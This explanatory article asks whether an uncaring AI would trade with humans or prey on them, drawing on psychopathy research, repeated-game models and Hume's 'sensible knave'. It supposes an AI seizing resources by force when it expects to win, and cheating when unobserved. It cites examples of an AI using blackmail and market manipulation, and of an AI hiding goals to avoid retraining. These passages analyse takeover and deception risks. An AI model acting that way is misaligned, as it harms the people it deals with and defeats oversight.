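# Would an AI without conscience trade with people? The argument from psychopathic people who cooperate for gain

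## What is the argument from psychopathic people to AI?

The argument from psychopathic people holds that an advanced artificial intelligence with no concern for humans might trade with them even where one would expect it to rob or destroy them. Some people seem to have little or no conscience, meaning a motive to avoid wronging others even when the wrong would go unpunished. Psychologists describe them as high in psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and often impulsiveness. Many of them nonetheless hold jobs, pay their debts and obey most laws, because they would lose more than they gained by doing otherwise. If self-interest can keep such people to a bargain, perhaps it can do the same for an AI.

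Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some people lack a conscience, or have very little of one.
2. Many of these people cooperate with others anyway, because cooperation pays them.
3. What moves them is incentive (the gains from keeping a bargain and the costs of breaking it), not sympathy.
4. An AI with no concern for humans would also respond to incentives.
5. So such an AI may also trade with humans, as long as trade pays it better than the alternatives.

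The conclusion depends on the conditions in its last clause, and critics mostly reply that those conditions would not last. One reply is that psychopathic people are weaker than the society around them, which can sack them, sue them or lock them up, while an AI that became stronger than its partners would not have this reason to behave. The other is that nobody trades with a partner who has nothing to offer, and an AI that could make everything it needed more cheaply by itself might have no use for humans.

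Parts of the argument have circulated since at least 2009, when the economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values*, compared choosing which robots to build with choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for a country where his skills are valued, good things are cheap, and theft and violence are kept in check, rather than choosing by what its inhabitants say about their values in surveys. Hanson applied the same test to robots and concluded that if they get what they want mainly by voluntary exchange, humans "shouldn't much care what exactly they want".

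Hanson did not mention psychopaths, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong prompted by his claims, did. Its author wanted to know how much of the peace among humans comes from law and how much from compassion, and considered "sociopaths" as people who live under the law without compassion. The author estimates, without giving figures, that they are "almost as safe to those around them as other people", though they cheat more, and cautions that they now live among people who have empathy and might act differently in a society of their own kind. The essay also contains early forms of both replies. The first is that an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined need not worry about the law. The second is that an agent able to seize a human's property would, at first glance, do so once the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more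 than anything the human might produce with it.

Other writers reach similar conclusions without drawing on psychology. Henry Thompson (2025) built an economic model in which a greedy superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks, chooses not to take everything. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, looks at how groups and species with conflicting goals have dealt with each other, and expects such an AI mostly to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a social contract that would give humans and AIs each a reason to cooperate, and Matthew Barnett, in his case for AI freedom, hopes law and property can play a similar role. Psychopathic people add evidence that models and historical parallels lack, because they are living agents whose behavior can be measured.

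### Psychopathy and how psychologists measure it

The modern picture of psychopathy goes back to Hervey Cleckley's book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* quotes the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's summary of Cleckley's portrait. It includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poverty of emotion and a lack of anxiety or guilt, but also a failure to learn from punishment or plan ahead. Those last two traits fit badly with the idea of someone who carefully weighs gains and losses, so the argument depends largely on which psychopathic people it refers to.

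Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson (2026), in *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem*, define psychopathy as a syndrome of manipulation, callous disregard for others' rights, stimulation-seeking, poor control of anger, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. The traits lie on a continuum, so "psychopath" names the upper end of a scale and not a separate kind of human being. Many people with these traits seldom meet the criminal justice system, and some manage for years within conventional society while harming the people around them. (Not everyone accepts the construct: Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, whom The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* quotes, thinks that virtually every claim about psychopathy has failed in testing.)

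The measure of psychopathy that researchers trust most is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institution's file on them and scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 points for no evidence of a trait, 1 for some and 2 for pervasive evidence, so totals run from 0 to 40, according to *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*. Researchers usually treat 30 and above as psychopathy, 21 to 29 as intermediate and anything lower as non-psychopathic (*Gray matter correlates of impulsivity in psychopathy and in the general population*).

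Most of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 has eight items on feelings and dealings with others, such as lack of remorse, shallow affect, pathological lying and conning. Factor 2 has ten on conduct and way of life, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and a lack of realistic long-term plans. A person who scored the maximum on every Factor 1 item and zero on the rest would total 16 points, far below the threshold of 30. The cool, self-controlled egoist whom the argument seems to need would therefore not count as a psychopath on the clinical checklist.

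The checklist also takes time and training, and the files it requires are not always available. According to *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, psychologists developed self-report questionnaires because of these limits. A common one is the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, which Levenson and colleagues designed for people outside prisons and clinics. Respondents rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for totals of 26 to 104. According to *Fast & furious*, an experiment with students, 16 items cover "primary" psychopathy, the selfish and callous side, and 10 cover "secondary" psychopathy, the impulsive and antisocial side. One primary item, reproduced in *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples*, is about feeling justified in doing anything one can get away with to succeed. A secondary item is about getting into shouting matches.

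In that same work, a Levenson total above 57 counts as high. The midpoint of the scale is 65, so a respondent can be in the high group even if their answers are, on average, on the milder side. A student who scores high on the Levenson scale may have little in common with a prisoner who scores 30 on the checklist, so findings about one do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

Antisocial personality disorder (ASPD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy but is much broader. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, bases it mainly on behaviour such as aggression, destruction of property, deceit, theft and serious rule-breaking. According to *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, only one criterion, absence of remorse, concerns the emotional traits central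 to psychopathy. *Cultivating conscience* reports that 47 percent of male prisoners and 21 percent of female prisoners have ASPD, compared with 2 to 3 percent of the general population. Chinchilla and colleagues use a conservative estimate that a third of people with ASPD are high in psychopathic traits, and note that a small minority of people with psychopathic traits do not meet the criteria for ASPD. Prison statistics about ASPD are therefore a poor guide to how people without conscience behave in general.

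"Sociopath" has no fixed meaning today. The first edition of the DSM (1952) used the label "sociopathic personality disturbance", and some clinicians preferred "sociopath" because the public confused "psychopath" with psychosis, according to Bond University's *What's the difference between a psychopath and a sociopath*. Writers on AI tend to use the word loosely for anyone without empathy.

### Trade, predation and the prisoner's dilemma

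An unaligned AI, in this debate, is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and does not value human welfare for its own sake. It need not be hostile to people. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example, retold in a popular article on AI and psychopaths (The Next Web, 2019), a machine built to make paperclips turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. If the machine needs steel that belongs to someone else, it can trade for it, in an exchange that both sides accept because each expects to gain. Or it can turn to predation, taking the steel by force, theft or fraud. The goal of making paperclips is compatible with either, so the machine's choice depends on what it would gain and lose by each.

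Game theorists study a small version of this choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two merchants have agreed to swap goods by post, and each must send a parcel before seeing what the other has sent. To cooperate is to send the goods. To defect, the selfish option, is to send an empty box. Each merchant then faces four possible payoffs, to which textbooks give standard names (the numbers are only illustrative):

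| | The other sends goods | The other sends an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| You send goods | Reward: 3 | Sucker's payoff: 0 |
| You send an empty box | Temptation: 5 | Punishment: 1 |

The dilemma arises because temptation is worth more than reward, reward more than punishment, and punishment more than the sucker's payoff (T > R > P > S). If the other merchant sends goods, sending an empty box earns 5 instead of 3. If the other sends nothing, it earns 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore earns more either way, but two merchants who both defect get 1 each, when honest dealing would have given them 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (2019) notes that the players nevertheless earn the most together by cooperating.

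If the first merchant has a conscience that makes cheating an honest partner feel as bad as losing 3 points, the temptation payoff falls to 5 − 3 = 2. That is less than the reward of 3, so this merchant sends the goods whenever the other seems likely to do so too. A second merchant without a conscience would keep the full 5, but a court that reliably fined cheats 3 points would reduce it to 2 and lead to the same choice. The argument relies on sanctions, meaning penalties that others impose for breaking a rule or a bargain, to take the place of guilt. Sanctions should work on any agent that compares payoffs, whatever the agent feels.

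Repeated dealings can make punishment possible without a court. The article in The Next Web argues that cooperation is worthwhile only when the same players keep meeting, because each can then punish the other for earlier selfishness. It also raises a concern about AI, because developers design many machine-learning systems to maximise a reward.

### "Amoral calculators"

Scholars have compared AI to psychopaths for purposes other than predicting trade. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) took the comparison from newspaper headlines and, in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, tried to establish what the two share. She found that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, and that both have instrumental rationality, the capacity to choose suitable means to one's ends. She calls them "amoral calculators".

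Nerantzi's evidence about psychopathic people includes work by the psychologist James Blair and colleagues, who asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child. Some answered that it is not socially acceptable. They knew the rule but treated it as a matter of etiquette. People with stronger psychopathic traits often have weaker affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feelings, but intact cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person feels. Manipulating people requires cognitive empathy but not affective empathy. For AI, Nerantzi relies on the standard textbook approach, in which designers aim for an agent that acts to best achieve the goals they assign it. She compares both the psychopathic person and this kind of AI with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory.

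Nerantzi compares AI only with "subclinical" psychopaths, whose Factor 1 traits are as pronounced as those of clinical psychopaths but whose Factor 2 traits are just mildly raised. They plan, avoid outbursts, and often do well in white-collar jobs, especially in finance. The argument about trade also depends on this type of psychopath.

Her paper, though, treats the likeness mainly as a cause for alarm. A calculator without morals takes whatever action serves its goal, and her examples are an AI that blackmails its opponent to win at chess and one that manipulates a market to raise profits. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) gives the same warning. It argues that psychopaths are dangerous because they win trust by imitating empathy well, and it treats an AI's displays of sympathy as a similar imitation. Neither work denies that an amoral agent might keep a bargain when doing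 so serves its goal. Both describe such an agent as the argument about trade does, but they focus on cases where another action serves its goal better.

Most of Nerantzi's paper is about blame. Courts hold psychopaths criminally responsible even though they lack moral emotions, and she reasons that anyone who approves of this cannot excuse an AI merely because it also lacks those emotions. Critics say it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer, but Nerantzi suggests looking instead at strictly economic motives for avoiding punishment.

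Fear is one point on which the analogy between psychopathic people and AI is weak. Psychopathic people may feel less anxiety than others, and Nerantzi cites a study that found they tolerate more pain, but they still feel pain. She sees insufficient evidence that any AI feels anything. The usual answer is that incentives can work without feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal on the liability of AI agents, considers the objection that penalties move humans only by causing fear and pain. It replies that an agent need only be goal-oriented, meaning that it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. Sekatskaya similarly argues that an AI values its survival if its internal states guide it toward courses of action that require its present make-up to continue, whether or not it fears ceasing to exist.

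Psychopathic people and AIs may also differ in impulsiveness. Many psychopathic people get into trouble by acting rashly, and the checklist includes impulsiveness as part of the condition. An AI might not have this weakness, and it might plan more steadily than even subclinical psychopaths. That would make it more sensitive to distant penalties, but also better at finding ways around them.

Prison works because a person is in one place at a time and cannot leave a copy outside. Software can run on many machines at once, so confining it is a different problem. However, developers can retrain an AI and overwrite its goals, which no court can do to a psychopath. Sekatskaya regards the possibility of retraining as a strong reason for an AI to conceal any goals its makers would not approve of.

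People also age and die. A forty-year-old swindler has a few decades to enjoy either what he steals or what a good reputation earns him, and he grows weaker over that time. An AI has no natural lifespan and might expect to outlast everyone it deals with. It therefore has longer to benefit from a partnership, and also longer to wait for a safe moment to break it.

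## When does trade pay a purely selfish agent better than predation?

A selfish agent keeps a bargain if it expects to gain more from future dealings than it could get immediately by cheating. The weight it gives the future depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. An agent with a δ of 0.9 values $10 next year at $9 today, and $10 the year after at $8.10. It values an income of $10 a year forever, starting now, at $100 today, because the sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

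### Cooperation in a repeated game

In a repeated game, where the same players meet many times, the harshest punishment is never to trust a defector again. Suppose each of the two merchants who swap goods by post sends full parcels until an empty one arrives, and then sends only empty ones. Is it worth cheating such a partner?

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma in which temptation (T) paid 5 points, reward (R) 2.5, punishment (P) 1 and the sucker's payoff (S) nothing. With those payoffs, a merchant who stays honest earns 2.5 in every period. One who cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later period. For any payoffs, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

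R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the students' payoffs, the threshold is 2.5/4, or 0.625. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 stays honest because honesty is worth about 8.3 points to it and cheating about 7.3. At 0.5, honesty is worth 5 points and cheating 6, so the agent cheats. If honest dealing earned 3 points each time instead of 2.5, the threshold would drop to 0.5, because a more valuable partnership is worth keeping even to a less patient agent.

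Experimenters simulate the discount factor by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether the game continues. A 75 percent chance of another round corresponds to a δ of 0.75. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that the prospect of further rounds made players much less opportunistic, roughly as theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that players cooperated less as they gained experience when the chance of another round was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

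Players may still defect when the chance of another round is above the threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimated how often players would cooperate in the opening round of a game whose payoffs put the threshold at one third. By a player's fifteenth game, the estimate was about 20 percent when the chance of another round was 0.105, 50 percent when it was 0.5, well above the threshold, and 81 percent when it was 0.895. The formula assumes that the other player will begin by cooperating, but real players cannot be sure of that. In the pooled data, people cooperated less when they stood to lose more by cooperating with a defector, although the payoff for doing so, S, does not appear in the formula.

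### What the threshold assumes

The merchant has a selfish reason not to cheat only if his partner could notice the cheating and know who did it. Suppose he can blame an empty box on thieves in the post office. If exposed, he would lose 1.5 points in every later period, which is worth 13.5 points today at a discount factor of 0.9. Cheating gains him 2.5 points, so he should cheat whenever the chance of exposure is below 2.5/13.5, or about 19 percent.

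The two must also expect to go on dealing with each other. The effective discount factor is the agent's patience multiplied by the chance of a next exchange. A merchant who values next year at 0.95 of this year, but sees only a 65 percent chance that the partnership will last until then, has an effective δ of about 0.62 and falls just short of the threshold. An AI that expects its makers to replace it within months might be in the same position, however much it cares about distant results. If both sides know which exchange will be the last, neither has a reason to be honest in it. Neither can then punish cheating in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange.

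Finally, the partner must have something to withhold. The cheat in the formula drops from 2.5 points a period to 1 because nobody else will offer him better terms. If he can earn 2 points a period without the partner, by finding strangers who have not heard of him or making the goods himself, the threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.83. Economists call such an alternative his outside option. If it gives him 2.5 points or more, he does better by cheating however patient he is.

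### Trading or raiding

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma a betrayed merchant can stop sending goods, but he still owns his warehouse. Predation can go further and take the warehouse as well. Consider an AI that makes paperclips and buys steel from a mill every year. It could go on buying, or it could try once to seize the mill. Six quantities matter (the values are only illustrative):

- g is what the AI gains from trading with the mill each year: 10.
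- V is what a successful raid yields at once, such as the steel in the yard: 150.
- s is what the AI gains from the seized mill in each later year, after the cost of running and guarding it: 2.
- L is the loss if the raid fails, including damage and any sanctions: 50.
- p is the chance that the raid succeeds.
- δ is the discount factor: 0.9.

A failed raid also ends trade for good. Trade is then the better choice if

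g/(1 − δ) > p[V + δs/(1 − δ)] − (1 − p)L

The left side is the value of trading forever, here 100. A successful raid is worth 168, made up of 150 immediately and 18 over all later years. A failed raid loses 50. The right side is therefore 168p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 100 when p is above about 0.69. If the AI could run the mill well by itself, so that s was 8, a successful raid would be worth 222, and raiding would be better than trading when p was above about 0.55.

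The table changes one value at a time from the first row.

| Change | Value of trading for ever | Value of a successful raid | A raid pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 2) | 100 | 168 | 0.69 |
| Seized mill yields more (s = 8) | 100 | 222 | 0.55 |
| Failure costs more (L = 100) | 100 | 168 | 0.75 |
| Trade yields more (g = 15) | 150 | 168 | 0.92 |
| Agent is more patient (δ = 0.95) | 200 | 188 | never |

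Adding 50 to the value of trade deters the raid far more than adding 50 to the penalty for failure, because the raider gives up the trade whether it wins or loses but suffers the penalty only if it loses. For the same reason, penalties can't deter an agent that is certain to win (when p is 1, L drops out of the formula). Such an agent will hold back only if a working partnership is worth more to it than the spoils.

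An AI's abilities affect several of these values at once. Skill at hacking or fighting would raise p, and skill at running a steel mill would raise s. The effect on g is harder to predict because it depends on comparative advantage, the ability to make something while giving up less of other goods. The model is simplified in that it allows only a single all-out attempt, whereas the greedy superintelligence in Thompson's model can tax people as well as trade with them or rob them. It also assumes that the AI knows the odds and values a gamble at its average result. An agent that dreaded ruin would require a better chance of winning than the table gives.

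### When patience favours predation

In the last row of the table, a more patient agent is less inclined to raid the mill, because the loot comes at once and the gains from trade come later. If the raid were the option that paid off later, a patient AI would be a more dangerous neighbour than a hasty one.

Suppose there is no steel in the yard (V = 0) and the AI is certain to win, but the seized mill would bring it 12 a year, compared with 10 from trade. Raiding loses the AI 10 in the first year, when it gets nothing, and gains it an extra 2 every year after that. Raiding is better than trading only if 12δ exceeds 10, which means a discount factor above 0.83, so only a patient enough AI attacks. At a discount factor of 0.8, trading is worth 50 and raiding 48. At 0.9, trading is worth 100 and raiding 108.

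As δ approaches 1, the one-off prize and the one-off penalty become trivial compared with the gains from all later years. An extremely patient agent in effect compares g, the yearly gain from trade, with p × s, the chance of winning multiplied by the yearly gain from conquest. An AI with no natural lifespan might reason this way. Its patience would then benefit people only if it gained more each year by trading with them than it could expect to gain by displacing them.

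Valuing the future can encourage conflict as well as cooperation. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models two agents who each divide a resource between production and arms. (The "shadow of the future" is the weight that later dealings have in a present choice.) The agent with more arms gets a larger share of what they jointly produce, and whoever does better in the first period starts the second with more resources. Arms therefore increase both an agent's share today and its strength tomorrow, and the later gain matters most to agents who value the future. In this model, waste rises with the agents' valuation of the future, contrary to the usual view that people who expect a long relationship behave better. Waste also rises with the potential growth of resources, the size of the initial endowments and the effectiveness of conflict. If advanced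 AI made economies grow much faster, an early advantage would be worth more, and by this reasoning the temptation to fight for one would grow too.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, explain that the threat of punishment fails in such cases because someone eliminated in the first fight cannot retaliate later. They tested the idea on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 points a round, and each student had to spend 30 points on arms in the first round. If both chose to split the prize, they kept spending 30 points on arms and were each left with 20 points every round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then got nothing.

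These payoffs fit the formula for trading or raiding, with g = 20, V = 40, s = 100, L = 30 and p = 0.5. Fighting pays once the chance of another round passes one third. The students chose to fight 27 percent of the time when there would be no further rounds, 63 percent when the chance of another was 0.5, and 66 percent when it was 0.75. One third is also the threshold for the game in Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, but there people cooperate more when another round is more likely. The difference is that a betrayed player in the prisoner's dilemma can still retaliate. The experiment is weak evidence about how readily people attack each other, because the instructions used the neutral words "split" and "flip" and a loss cost a student less than a dollar. It does show that students respond to the prospect of lasting dominance roughly in line with the formula.

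Trade can still be useful against a patient rival. *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken 2008) models agents who can both raid each other and trade voluntarily over two periods. In the first period, the 1996 result reversed, and agents who valued the future more raided less and traded more. In the second period, they did more of both. Trade survives in this model only if loot is hard enough to use, or if attack takes enough resources relative to defence. If defending goods takes twice as many resources as attacking them, trade disappears once a raider can use more than about 71 percent of what it takes. When loot is worthless to the thief, the agents only trade. Much of what people own might be worth little to a human conqueror, since a captured hospital is not much use without its doctors. How much it would be worth to an AI depends on whether the AI can do the doctors'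 work.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, ask when peace between two trading countries can last. The countries dispute a resource and cannot bind themselves today to a division of it tomorrow. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain is hard to reach because one side could later gain by breaking it. Peace can therefore require both countries to keep paying for arms, while a war, however destructive, would end that expense for the winner. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that peace is more stable when war destroys a lot, when the gains from trade are large and when the countries discount the future heavily. If war is destructive enough, peace holds even when there is almost nothing to gain from trade.

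In this model, when war is only moderately destructive and the two countries' goods are fairly similar, peace is stable only if one country is sufficiently richer than the other. Equally rich countries spend more on arms, so each would save more by eliminating its rival. When wealth is unequal, the poorer country has few resources to arm with and less to gain from attacking. The richer country spends less on deterring it, and can use its strength to get a larger share of the disputed resource without giving up trade. That offers some hope for people dealing with a stronger AI, though the poorer country survives partly because it makes something its neighbour wants, and it may have to accept a bad bargain.

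### Hume's "sensible knave"

An agent can also prey on a partner without an all-out raid, by cheating a little when nobody is looking and continuing to trade. David Hume describes this kind of agent in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argues that virtue nearly always serves the virtuous person's interest, but he has doubts about one virtue, justice, which includes respect for other people's property. Society could not exist without justice, but a single theft will not bring society down. A "sensible knave" may therefore think that an occasional dishonest act would add a good deal to his fortune without seriously harming the social order he depends on. By this reasoning, the wisest man is the one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

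In the repeated game, a selfish agent acts like the knave once the chance of exposure varies from one occasion to the next. A merchant with the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9 is honest when that chance is over 19 percent and cheats when it is lower. Suppose 95 of his 100 parcels go by a tracked service that would certainly expose him, and the other five go on a ship that often loses its cargo. He sends 95 full boxes and five empty ones. Most of his partners would sincerely call him honest. A merchant whose conscience outweighed the gain from cheating would send 100 full boxes, tracked or not.

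This weakens one of the premises of the argument from psychopathic people. Many of them keep their bargains, but we would expect this both if incentives hold them in check and if they are knaves, who keep most of their bargains too. Records of good behaviour come largely from occasions when somebody could check, so they contain little about the bargains that were broken. If an AI had access to a bank's computers or a power grid, a single broken bargain could do great damage.

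Hume admits that it would be hard to satisfy anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. He thinks a man whose heart does not rebel against that reasoning has lost "a considerable motive to virtue" and will behave accordingly. One of his replies is that even a knave who is never caught is a dupe, because he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This may comfort an honest reader, but it can hardly move someone who takes no pleasure in having a good character. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to think paperclips are worthless.

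The other reply is that knaves make mistakes. Hume writes that they intend to cheat in moderation and in secret, but then give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation and everyone's trust for good. This describes impulsive psychopathic people rather well. A steadier planner would make this mistake less often, but it would still have to know when cheating was safe. If the merchant cannot tell which five of his parcels are going by ship, he faces a 95 percent chance of exposure on each parcel, so he sends full boxes every time. Even if his partners tracked only one parcel in four, chosen at random and without his knowledge, that would be enough to keep him honest, as long as he cared about losing their business.

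## Do people high in psychopathy cooperate in experiments when it pays?

If incentives can take the place of a conscience, people high in psychopathy should behave worst when nobody can punish them, and much like other people when a partner can refuse, retaliate or leave. Lower average cooperation among them would not refute the argument, because a selfish agent defects when defecting is safe. A better test is whether the gap in cooperation between them and other people narrows when partners can respond in these ways.

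### Forty rounds with the same partner

Balbuena and colleagues had Canadian students play the prisoner's dilemma 40 times with the same partner. Their payoffs are the ones used above to calculate how patient an agent must be to stay honest. They recruited 60 players from 448 male students who had filled in the Levenson questionnaire, 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. The high scorers averaged 65.7, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, and the low scorers averaged 45.

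The players in each pair sat back to back and could not talk. Each player was paid $5 plus one cent per point, so two students who always cooperated would each have earned an extra dollar. Nine pairs had two high scorers, eight had two low scorers and 13 had one of each.

Balbuena and colleagues expected the high scorers to defect more often, but could not show that they did. The odds that a high scorer would defect were 1.35 times those for a low scorer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.47. High scorers may have been slightly more cooperative than low scorers, or their odds of defecting may have been more than twice as high. With 60 players, the experiment could rule out a huge difference but not a moderate one.

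The partner's last move had a clearer effect. A player's odds of defecting were 2.34 times as high when the partner had just defected as when the partner had cooperated. Pairs with one high and one low scorer defected least, with about half the odds of the other pairs. Two low scorers defected on each other roughly as much as two high scorers did, which the researchers found puzzling. They suggest that the low scorers may have distrusted their partners or disliked the thought of losing.

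High scorers did defect more often after a partner had defected, 78 percent of the time compared with 68 percent for low scorers. In the first round or after a partner had cooperated, the rates were 42 and 45 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Balbuena and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people may deter others from cheating because they punish it harshly. That is possible, but nobody asked the students why they defected, and some may only have been protecting themselves. The statistical test also treats each student's 40 choices as independent, so the difference after a partner's defection is less certain than it looks.

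High scorers won an average total of 73.5 points, and low scorers won 74. After adjusting for the players' moves and pairings, the researchers estimated that a high scorer earned about half a point more per round than a low scorer, but that two high scorers playing each other each lost about a point per round, so any advantage depended on having a low-scoring partner. An earlier experiment that varied the share of high scorers in a group also found less cooperation in groups with more of them.

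These results give the argument some support, since students with more psychopathic traits cooperated about as much as students with fewer. But neither group cooperated much, and one cent per point is a weak incentive.

### Strict partners and lenient ones

Balbuena and colleagues then simulated how the two kinds of student would fare over many generations. They represented each kind only by how often it defected with and without provocation, and added a third player, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The population began with 90 percent low scorers, 5 percent high scorers and 5 percent tit-for-tat. Matches lasted between one and 40 rounds. After each generation, the types that had earned more than average became more common and the others less common, until two of the three had almost died out.

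The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, and tit-for-tat took over every time, after about 11,200 generations on average. They then replaced it with "Prodigal" tit-for-tat, which defects without provocation 15 percent of the time and doesn't retaliate against 15 percent of defections. With this change, the high scorers took over in all 50 runs, after about 57,200 generations.

Tit-for-tat won because it did well against itself, even though it scored slightly less than its other opponents. Over 40 rounds it averaged 78 points against low scorers, who got 82, and 74 points against high scorers, who got 78. But two tit-for-tat players never defect on each other, so each gets the full 100 points, while two high scorers get only 75 each. The laxer version loses much of this advantage because when one player defects, the other usually defects in return, and the rounds of mutual defection that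 follow lower their average to 86.

The simulation shows that strict and honest partners can do better than people who behave like these students, but it cannot show whether such partners would make a selfish person cooperate. Its high and low scorers differ by only a few percentage points, and the result depends on letting those small differences compound over thousands of generations. The simulated players also cannot learn. The high scorers keep defecting without provocation against tit-for-tat and earn 78 points, when steady cooperation would have earned them 100. A selfish agent that noticed this would start cooperating.

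Balbuena and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mokros and colleagues (2008) compared 24 psychopathic men in forensic psychiatric care with 24 men from the general population. Each man played repeatedly against a computer program that retaliated only after two defections in a row. The patients defected more often and, according to *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, earned more by doing so.

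This result is quite good evidence that psychopathic people respond to incentives, though it looks bad for the claim that they cooperate. Against such a lenient opponent, a player can defect every second round without penalty. Someone without a conscience would be likely to exploit that, much as Hume's knave cheats when he expects to get away with it. A program that retaliated immediately after every defection would have been a better test of whether the patients could be deterred.

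Baggio and Benning (2022), as Balbuena and colleagues report, varied how harshly the opponent punished. Fearless dominance, a part of psychopathy that involves boldness and little fear of other people, helped players against forgiving opponents and hurt them against harsh ones. Balbuena and colleagues infer that psychopathic people adjust their selfishness to what the opponent will tolerate. But if players high in fearless dominance had adjusted fully, they should not have done worse than others against a harsh opponent, so some of them may have kept provoking it.

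In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Testori, Harris and colleagues, 2019), 192 people played 30 rounds online against another program, which retaliated only after two defections in a row. The players imagined that they owned an electronics shop and chose between the standard price (cooperation) and a sale price (defection). Fearless dominance also stood out in this study, as people higher in it cooperated slightly less (a correlation of −0.17). Self-centred impulsivity, another part of psychopathy, made no detectable difference.

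After each round, the players saw a short video of a face. In some conditions it smiled when they cooperated or looked sad when they defected. Testori and colleagues expected highly psychopathic players to respond differently from others, but the faces had no clear effect on anyone. The researchers think players may have found them unrealistic or manipulative. Players who thought they faced a human kept up cooperation more than players who knew they faced a computer, and psychopathy did not change this.

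The experiment is weak evidence about incentives, because everyone received £2 whatever they scored. Many players also chose badly. Alternating between the two prices would have brought an average profit of 34 percent a round, always cooperating 29 percent and always defecting 21 percent. Yet always defecting was the pattern that best fitted more than half of the players. Low cooperation in this game may reflect a competitive mood or a lack of thought as much as shrewd self-interest.

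Older studies of repeated games have had mixed results. Testori and colleagues cite an experiment by Widom (1976) in which men high in psychopathic traits were no more likely to defect than others. Rilling and colleagues (2007) studied 30 people from outside prisons and clinics, and found that men who scored higher on the Levenson psychopathy questionnaire cooperated less. The effect disappeared when they measured psychopathy in the same people with a different questionnaire.

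### One meeting, and partners worth keeping

In a game played only once, the partner cannot retaliate. *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) reports on such games in two Greek prisons, where inmates played anonymously for money credited to their personal accounts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 3 each, and a lone defector got 9 while his partner got 1. Of 105 inmates, 55 percent cooperated. Defectors averaged 62.4 on the Levenson psychopathy scale and cooperators 54.7, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

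The inmates also played a trust game. The first player could end the game at once, in which case both got €10, or trust the second player with a larger sum. If trusted, the second player could split the money equally, at €20 each, or keep €35 and leave €5. About two thirds of the inmates in the second role shared equally. They averaged 54.6 on the Levenson psychopathy scale, compared with 64.8 for those who kept the larger share. Psychopathy made no difference to whether inmates in the first role trusted the second player.

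An inmate who kept the €35 broke no promise and faced no punishment, so these results are what one would expect of people with less conscience. They do not show whether the same inmates would have shared if their partner could have responded to their choice. They also suggest that questionnaire scores are only loosely related to a person's circumstances, since even the inmates who defected scored lower on average than the "high" students in Balbuena and colleagues' experiment. However, the experimenters had the impression that some inmates doubted the team was independent of the prison authorities, so inmates may not have answered entirely honestly.

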